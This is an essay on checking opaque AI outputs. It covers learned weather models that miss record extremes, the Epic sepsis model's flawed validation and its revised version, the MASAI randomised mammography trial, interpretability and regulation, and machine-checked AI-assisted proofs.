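| Cloud cover | Too few clear skies and too few overcast ones |
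| Wind about 20 km up | Worse, though by less than the previous version |

Several of these weaknesses come from the way the developers scored the network in training. Suppose 100 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, and each is equally likely. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 100 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 20,000, so its total averages 10,000. A forecast of 50 mm for both towns is always wrong by 50 mm in each, for a total squared error of 5,000. This blurred forecast gets the better score even though it never predicts the 100 mm that might cause a flood. Average squared error is a surrogate measure of how useful a forecast is, and a network trained to minimize it learns to produce blurred forecasts.

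An ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, avoids much of this problem because each forecast can put the storm in a different place. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF made operational an AIFS ensemble of 51 forecasts, whose training rewarded a realistic range of outcomes (ECMWF, 2025).

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with three systems. The first, AIGFS, makes a single forecast. In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain that they built it by further training a Google DeepMind model to imitate NOAA's physics model. According to TechSpot, AIGFS uses 0.3% of the physics model's computing power per forecast, excluding training. The second is an ensemble that stays skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics ensemble.

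The third system combines the learned and physics ensembles. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that it consistently beat both in early tests. Part of the gain may come from having more forecasts, but the gain also suggests that the two kinds of model make different mistakes.

In late 2026 ECMWF still runs both physics-based and machine-learned models. It is also testing machine-learned forecasts of waves and sea ice, and on 4 December it announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

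### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

A model's good average scores are little evidence of how well it forecasts the rarest storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this directly by removing strong storms from a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, and prepared five versions of the 1979–2015 archive. They trained 25 networks, five on each version, and used them to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

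| Left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 cyclones (also 25% of the data) | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Much better in that basin than with none at all |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Much better in that basin than with none at all |

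The second row shows that having less data was not the only reason the networks in the third row did badly. Those networks behaved as if cyclones had a maximum strength slightly above that of the strongest in their training data. When a forecast started from a storm already above that maximum, they predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, but every forecast from these networks showed the storm weakening at first and never exceeding roughly Category 3. Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable.

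The standard checks would not have revealed the problem. Networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on all the data at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest ones. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast winds and pressures fitted together as physics requires. Near the storm's centre they didn't, but this was equally true of the networks trained on all the data.

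What networks learned from strong cyclones elsewhere did carry over to the western Pacific. Networks trained without any strong cyclones from that region could still predict that such storms would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms tested there they matched the networks trained on all the data. Training on storms outside the tropics didn't help, even when their central pressure was just as low, probably because those storms get their energy differently. So the tested range of a learned model seems to depend more on the kind of storm than on its location.

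### Later evidence on extremes

In April 2024 a storm brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast both predicted over 50 mm five days ahead, which looks like a counterexample to the cyclone experiment.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, argue that GraphCast's forecast of heavy rain in Dubai drew on heavier rain from similar storms elsewhere in its training data. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. Its rain forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressures stayed good. This is strong evidence that GraphCast was using what it had learned from other places, but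 weaker evidence that it couldn't have extrapolated from smaller storms, because the altered data understated how much rain such storms bring. Removing the storms from the training data, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test, but retraining GraphCast from scratch was too expensive.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a grid point broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. This gave about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, though a single heatwave could account for many of them. GraphCast and two other learned models mostly beat ECMWF's physics model on ordinary days, but the physics model forecast the records better at almost every lead time. The wider the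 margin by which a record was broken, the more the learned models underestimated the extreme.

The three learned models also tended to go wrong on the same events, like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so a forecaster shouldn't be very reassured when several of the models agree.

Zhang and colleagues tested models that make single, blurred forecasts, and newer models do better in some ways. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's FGN ensemble predicted cyclone locations better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But the peak winds it predicted were still too weak, perhaps partly because the ERA5 data used in training understates cyclone winds.

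A model called WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from a database of observed cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, the model predicted path, strength and size as accurately as the leading operational models, but at least a day further ahead. This is good evidence against the claim that learned models can't predict a cyclone's strength. Nobody removed the strongest storms before training, so the results don't show how well the model would predict a storm stronger than any in the database.

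Another possible remedy is to add artificial storms to the training data, though these are only as realistic as the weather model that produces them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model until the simulated storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower.

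### The missing butterfly effect

In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast at first, especially in thunderstorms, and then spread to larger weather systems, which is known as the butterfly effect. The smaller the disturbance, the faster it grows, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

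Researchers test whether a model reproduces the rapid early growth of small differences by running it many times from almost identical starting points and measuring how quickly the forecasts diverge. Physics models show this growth, but Selz and Craig found that in several learned models small differences grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is connected to why the forecasts are so good. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so a network can learn their typical effect on large weather systems without also picking up their rapidly growing errors. The team tested this on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere. Networks trained on every detail reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the large-scale part.

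They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a learned model that comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. This second result is less convincing, because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to build up.

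Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer ensemble models, including the AIFS ensemble. In all four, differences between forecasts spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should. They also conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of these differences. But at about 400 kilometres, the smallest of the three scales whose growth they tracked over time, three of the models started with differences that were already as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, started with differences small enough to test the conclusion, and it did not reproduce the fast growth. The tests used only one starting date.

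Learned models respond realistically to some disturbances. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes using one to search for the small changes that would most alter a cyclone forecast. Those changes also grew quickly in a physics model.

The missing effect probably matters little for everyday forecasting, because today's measurement errors are fairly large and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that both kinds of model respond to large disturbances in much the same way. It would matter more if a government used a learned model to decide whether to buy better weather satellites, since the model would probably overestimate how much they would help.

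### Why forecasts are easy to check

Weather forecasting is one of the most favourable cases for overseeing unexplained outputs, because a weather centre soon finds out whether a forecast was right. AIFS makes about 1,460 global forecasts a year, and ECMWF can compare every one with what happened. Neither testing a model nor issuing a forecast changes the weather. Developers can also test a new model on decades of past weather before anyone relies on it, provided they keep those years out of its training data.

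Running the physics model in parallel adds a fair comparison, because both models forecast the same weather from the same starting point. It can also warn forecasters of an error before the storm arrives. If one model predicts a Category 3 cyclone and the other a Category 5, they know that at least one forecast is wrong, even if they don't know which model to believe.

Daily scoring works much worse for rare events. The world has about five to seven Category 5 cyclones a year. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of them would take 300 storms without a miss, by the rule of three, or about 50 years. Ordinary weather also dominates the average scores, which is why they didn't reveal the problem in the cyclone experiment. Weather centres could partly address this by publishing separate scores for record-breaking events, and by training a version of each new model without the strongest storms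 to test how well it forecasts them.

### What would be lost without the physics model

AIFS gets its starting conditions from an analysis made with the help of the physics model. Most of its training data comes from ERA5, which ECMWF made with an earlier version of the same model. ECMWF says that AIFS "still depends on traditional weather forecasting". When the physics model changes, the analyses change too, and the developers have to retrain AIFS. ECMWF is now producing the replacement for ERA5, with the first data due towards the end of 2027 (ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026)).

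ECMWF is also working on a model that could do without all this. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that learns from observations alone and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. The prototype now runs every day in real time and can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving. So far it uses only some of the available instruments, and it still has to cope with gaps, delays and changes in the observing system that a carefully prepared test archive doesn't contain.

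If AI-DOP succeeds, weather centres will be able to make forecasts without a physics model, and the savings will make it tempting to retire the physics model. They would lose the model that has done better on record-breaking weather, and the gain that NOAA found from combining physics and learned models. They would also lose their best independent check. Observations would still show that a forecast had been wrong, but only after the event. If a learned model's scores fell as the climate changed, nobody could easily tell whether the model was failing or the weather had become harder to predict.

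The case for retiring the physics model would be stronger if learned models had matched it on record-breaking weather for several years and had passed tests on storms left out of their training. Until then, a centre could save money by running the physics model less often or on a coarser grid. This would make it a weaker check on the learned models, but would keep it working and retain staff who know how to run it.

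## Hospital prediction and cancer screening software

It's harder to check medical software's predictions than weather forecasts, because doctors treat the patients and so can change the outcomes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that predicts sepsis before any outsider had tested it properly. When one hospital tested it, the program missed two-thirds of cases. Swedish researchers, by contrast, tested breast-screening software in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who used it found more cancers than those who didn't, with little more than half the work.

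### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to more than half of American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The model ran inside the records software, scored every patient every 15 minutes, and could alert staff when a score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic had built it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

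Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents and related studies put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

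In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults and found an AUC of only 0.63. The study's figures imply these results at the alert threshold Michigan used:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
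| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. A program that never sent an alert would have classified 93% of the stays correctly, compared with 80% for Epic's model, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of performance when a condition is rare.

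Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Epic identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients. The Michigan team ignored scores that came after a doctor had acted.

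Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the setting for each kind of user. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed even more cases. Identifying the 183 patients was a real benefit, but the model flagged 38 patients for each of them.

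A second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, showed more clearly how the model could look accurate without being useful. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's AUC was 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors use when they suspect a serious infection. The model's predictions seem to have been based partly on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

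### The second version

Epic had started work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new model used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised each hospital to train the model on its own patients before using it, according to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (STAT).

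Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. It did almost as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it no longer depended mainly on doctors' suspicions.

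False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

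The live alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order both. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by having the model score every patient at the nine hospitals of one health system, Mass General Brigham, for almost six months without showing doctors the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. For one definition, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactic acid test, so the new version's accuracy may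 still depend partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

A silent test is a low-risk first stage for a rollout, because a bad model can't mislead anyone during it. Hospitals could have run one in 2018. Instead, many bought the first version and found it sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or administrators turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the model saves lives.

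### A randomised trial of breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may miss a cancer. Radiologists are scarce and most mammograms are normal, so the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could identify which ones needed a second reader.

The trial used Transpara, a commercial neural network that its developers had trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first looked at the images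 without the marks, then turned the marks on. They always made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests. If the software failed to analyse an examination, two radiologists read it as usual.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four sites in southern Sweden. After each woman's images were taken, a computer randomly assigned them to the new procedure or to ordinary double reading. Neither the woman nor the person who took the images knew which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in unmeasured ways, so a large difference in results must come from the procedure or from chance. The radiologists knew which group they were reading because they could see the scores. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so the best readers couldn't all end up reading for the same group.

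The investigators reported the results in three stages. The first was a safety check after 80,000 women had taken part. The investigators could have stopped the trial if the new procedure was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. It found 6.1, and ordinary reading found 5.1. The limit was lenient, since detection could have fallen by more than a third without reaching it. The check also came late, when about 40,000 women had already been through the new procedure. But an earlier check would have been much less reliable. With 5,000 women in each group, a fall from 5 to 3 per 1,000 would mean 15 cancers instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

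*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported on cancers found and workload for all the women. In the last stage, researchers waited two years for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These tend to be more aggressive, and some were visible on the earlier mammogram.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
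|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The new procedure found 29% more cancers at screening, with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The increase in cancers found is too large to attribute to chance.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. Many reports, including Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, gave a reduction of 12%. But Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. They had decided in advance that the procedure would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial showed that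 the new procedure wasn't much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

### What the trial leaves open

Nobody has shown that the software prevents deaths. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. It's a much closer surrogate than extra heartbeats were for the heart-rhythm drugs, but the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths. According to a 2025 New Statesman column, mammography prevents about one breast cancer death for every 1,000 women screened over a decade. Even if the software made screening 10% better at preventing deaths, it would save only about five more of the 53,000 women in its group over ten years.

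Finding more cancers can also do harm. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and women who learn of them may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy. According to the same column, three women receive such a diagnosis for each woman screening saves. In MASAI, the group with AI had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. So most of the extra cancers found would have either appeared after the two years or never appeared at all.

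The types of cancer found give some grounds for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into nearby tissue, and most of those were small. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which haven't spread and may never do so, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade of the main in situ type. However, ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* notes that finding more in situ cancers at screening didn't reduce the number diagnosed between screens. The next rounds of screening should help show whether the software mainly finds dangerous cancers early, because if it does, fewer advanced ones should turn up later.

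The trial also tested the software under limited conditions. All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine, one version of the software and mostly experienced radiologists. Sweden recalls few women for further tests, and the investigators didn't record race or ethnicity. Other programmes have reported similar gains in detection. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, cites two studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, but neither assigned women at random.

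How radiologists use the software may also change. During the trial they recalled only 39% of the women in its highest-risk category, so they clearly weren't just following the score, but Lång and colleagues warn that good results could make them rely on it too much over time. Transpara will change as well, and the investigators have kept the trial's mammograms to test new versions on. This is a good way to catch an update that misses cancers the old version found, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new version.

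### The pneumonia model and asthma

Accuracy tests can miss a serious fault that an explanation reveals. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model.

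Another of the models learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. The rule fit the records, but a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The neural network had learned from the same records and probably had the same fault, but nobody could check, so the researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients.

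Testing the network on more records of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because those patients would also have had intensive care. A trial that sent patients home on the network's advice would have exposed the fault, but some of them would have died, whereas reading the rule put no patients at risk.

Doctors spotted the mistake because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. An equally misleading rule about a blood measurement that nobody understood might look plausible to them. They could also reject a rule that was surprising but true.

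Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, such as age or blood pressure, and from some pairs of factors. Doctors can see each contribution as a graph and correct any that look wrong. This model learned the asthma rule too, along with similar rules for chest pain and heart disease, and was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried.

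### Accuracy or explanation first

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Like Howick, he cites treatments that work for unknown reasons, such as lithium, and theories that misled doctors. He thinks regulators should ask for good evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a particular task, and should restrict its use to that task. He also warns that people may mistake an interpretable model's associations for causes.

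MASAI is the kind of test London wants. It compared the whole procedure, including the radiologists, with ordinary practice, and nobody needed to know how the network recognised a tumour. The sepsis model is a harder case for him. Epic's accuracy figures looked good but measured the wrong thing, because a model that recognises sepsis after the doctor does isn't much use. London could fairly reply that this was bad validation, and that a proper test exposed it without anyone explaining the model. But to design that test, the researchers had to suspect that the records contained traces of the doctors' own decisions. Having some idea of how a system gets its answers often helps people choose the right test.

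The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues for models that people can understand from the start, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. She says these models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or test results. One of her examples is a rule a few lines long that uses age, sex and past offences to predict rearrest about as well as a secret commercial program used in American courts. She adds that companies have little reason to look for such rules, because it's hard to charge for something so simple.

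Epic's first model was already fairly simple. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in the patient's record by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the full list of weights could have seen that it included antibiotic orders, and should then have suspected that the model was following the doctors' decisions. Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency", while the Michigan researchers complained that outsiders couldn't inspect a proprietary model. Even a model simple enough to understand can go unexamined for years if the people with access don't inspect it or if access is denied to those who want to.

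The second version is more complicated and more accurate. It combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its better accuracy doesn't refute Rudin, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and had hospitals train the model on their own patients, and a simple model with the same changes might have done as well. Her argument is weaker for mammograms, because a pixel means nothing by itself and a readable list of weights would be useless. She points to networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, but there is better evidence that Transpara works in practice.

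Another option is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticise this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A common method colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's answer. If the coloured area covers part of the lung and the edge of the heart, a doctor still can't tell whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia, the shape of the heart or something irrelevant. People tend to assume that the model relied on the features they would have looked for. The explanation method can also be wrong, so the doctor now has two opaque systems to worry about.

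They conclude that such explanations can't yet justify trusting a decision about one patient, and that careful validation is a better safeguard. Even accurate explanations may make mistakes harder to catch. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021), people who could see how a simple model priced flats were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake.

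Transpara's marks resemble these coloured areas in showing where the software found something suspicious but not why. In MASAI this didn't matter much, because the marks were part of the procedure under test. If the marks had misled radiologists, the resulting missed cancers and false alarms would have appeared in the trial's results. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the scores.

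Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many patients, and they might have done so for the sepsis model. If a rough analysis of thousands of alerts had shown that scores jumped whenever a doctor ordered antibiotics, that would have justified running the test that Michigan ran in 2024, even if the analysis was unreliable for individual patients.

### Rules in the United States

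The FDA regulates medical software as a device and applies stricter rules to riskier devices. Most AI devices reach the market after the company shows they are about as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. The FDA doesn't usually ask for a randomised trial. For breast-screening software, the evidence can come from old mammograms whose outcomes are known.

Updates used to be difficult because a significant change needed a new application. Since 2022, the law has let a company get advance approval for a plan that lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. It can then make those changes without applying again.

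After approval, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices. Such reporting works badly for prediction software. When a model gives a low score to a patient who later develops sepsis, the case looks like an ordinary one that everyone missed, so nobody is likely to report it. Finding the problem requires comparing thousands of scores with patients' outcomes, and federal device rules don't generally make hospitals do that.

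American law has no general requirement that medical devices provide explanations for their outputs, but software that does so can be exempt from device regulation. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises doctors isn't a device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its advice themselves and don't have to rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. Hospitals adopted Epic's first model without any FDA review. In 2022, FDA guidance classed sepsis alarm software as a device, and in January 2026 the agency relaxed parts of that guidance.

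Since 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell certified patient-record software to give customers information about the predictive models they supply, including what data went into them and how well they did in tests. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping this requirement.

### Rules in the European Union

In late 2026, the EU still regulates this software mainly through its medical device law. Software that helps diagnose disease generally needs a certificate from an independent body, which reviews the company's clinical evidence. The company must keep collecting data after it starts selling the product, and needs further approval for significant changes. Like the FDA, the EU doesn't normally require a randomised trial.

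The AI Act will add duties for most AI medical devices that need such a certificate:

- Companies must manage risks, check that their training data are suitable, and state how accurate the system is.
- Users must get enough information to interpret the output and use it properly, and the people overseeing the system must be able to overrule it.
- Companies must monitor performance and report serious incidents, while hospitals must monitor the system in use and suspend it if it seems dangerous.
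- A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the company described the change in advance.

None of these duties covers medical devices yet. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028. In December it proposed that medical devices mostly stay under their own law instead.

The Act requires companies to provide information about their software, but not to explain how it arrives at its results. A company could probably comply by stating what Transpara's scores mean, how often they are wrong and which patients it tested them on. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, but only for a separate list of uses. That list includes systems that decide which emergency patients doctors see first, but not software that reads mammograms.

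## Proofs that computers can check and people cannot follow

Hospitals had to follow thousands of patients to find out how well a prediction model worked, and the answer held only for hospitals like theirs. Mathematics has a much stronger kind of check. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it, and the theorem then holds for every case it describes. This happened in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof, written with AI, is 17 million lines of code. Experts confirmed within about a day that it was correct, but nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

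### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes the many steps that ordinary proofs leave for an expert to fill in, so people write it in a special language and a computer checks it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls Lean the most popular such language among mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains many definitions and theorems that people have already formalised.

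A very small example shows the idea. Start with 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1) and so on. Two rules define addition:

- Rule 1: a + 0 = a
- Rule 2: a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Here is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) | 2 means S(1) |
| = S(2 + 1) | Rule 2, with a = 2 and b = 1 |
| = S(2 + S(0)) | 1 means S(0) |
| = S(S(2 + 0)) | Rule 2, with a = 2 and b = 0 |
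| = S(S(2)) | Rule 1, with a = 2 |
| = S(3) = 4 | 3 means S(2), and 4 means S(3) |

At each step, the checker confirms that the stated rule turns the previous expression into the new one. This doesn't require understanding what a number is. If the second step had cited rule 1, the checker would have rejected the proof, because 2 + S(1) doesn't have the form a + 0.

A short proof can also settle infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. The claim holds for 0 because 0 + 0 = 0 by rule 1. If it holds for some number k, so that 0 + k = k, then by rule 2, 0 + S(k) = S(0 + k) = S(k), so it holds for the next number too. A further rule, induction, lets us conclude that it holds for every number.

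Testing can't prove that a mathematical claim holds in every case, and it can mislead badly. One standard formula overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x that anyone has tried. But a mathematician proved in 1914 that the formula underestimates it for some larger x, and the first such x may be near 10^316.

Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean accepts a proof only after a small program called the kernel has checked it. People, search programs and AI models can all help write the proof, and nobody has to trust any of them. Cheating is also much harder than it was for Volkswagen, whose engineers beat the emissions test because they knew how it worked. Even with complete information about how the kernel works, an AI model can get a theorem accepted only by supplying a valid proof, provided the kernel has no bugs.

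### From the four-colour theorem to formal proofs

Mathematicians began arguing in 1976 about proofs too long to read. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer spent over 1,000 hours checking them. Mathematicians debated whether the pair had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. According to *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026), the proof won acceptance partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the checking program.

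In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Nobody had to trust the program used in the original proof any more, though the cases were no easier for a person to check. Thomas Hales also turned to formal proof, because the referees of his computer-assisted proof about the densest way to stack balls would say only, after years of work, that they were 99% certain it was correct. He led a team that finished a formal version in 2014.

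In all these examples, people understood the main argument before a computer checked the details.

### AI results from 2026

Some AI proofs are readable. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, using tools from number theory that nobody had thought to apply (Jeannot, 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof themselves.

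The Jacobian conjecture was even easier to check. It concerns maps made from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In this example the determinant is always 1, and sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the map.

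By July 2026, work with Anthropic's Fable model had produced a counterexample that refutes the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. In an explanation published that month, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

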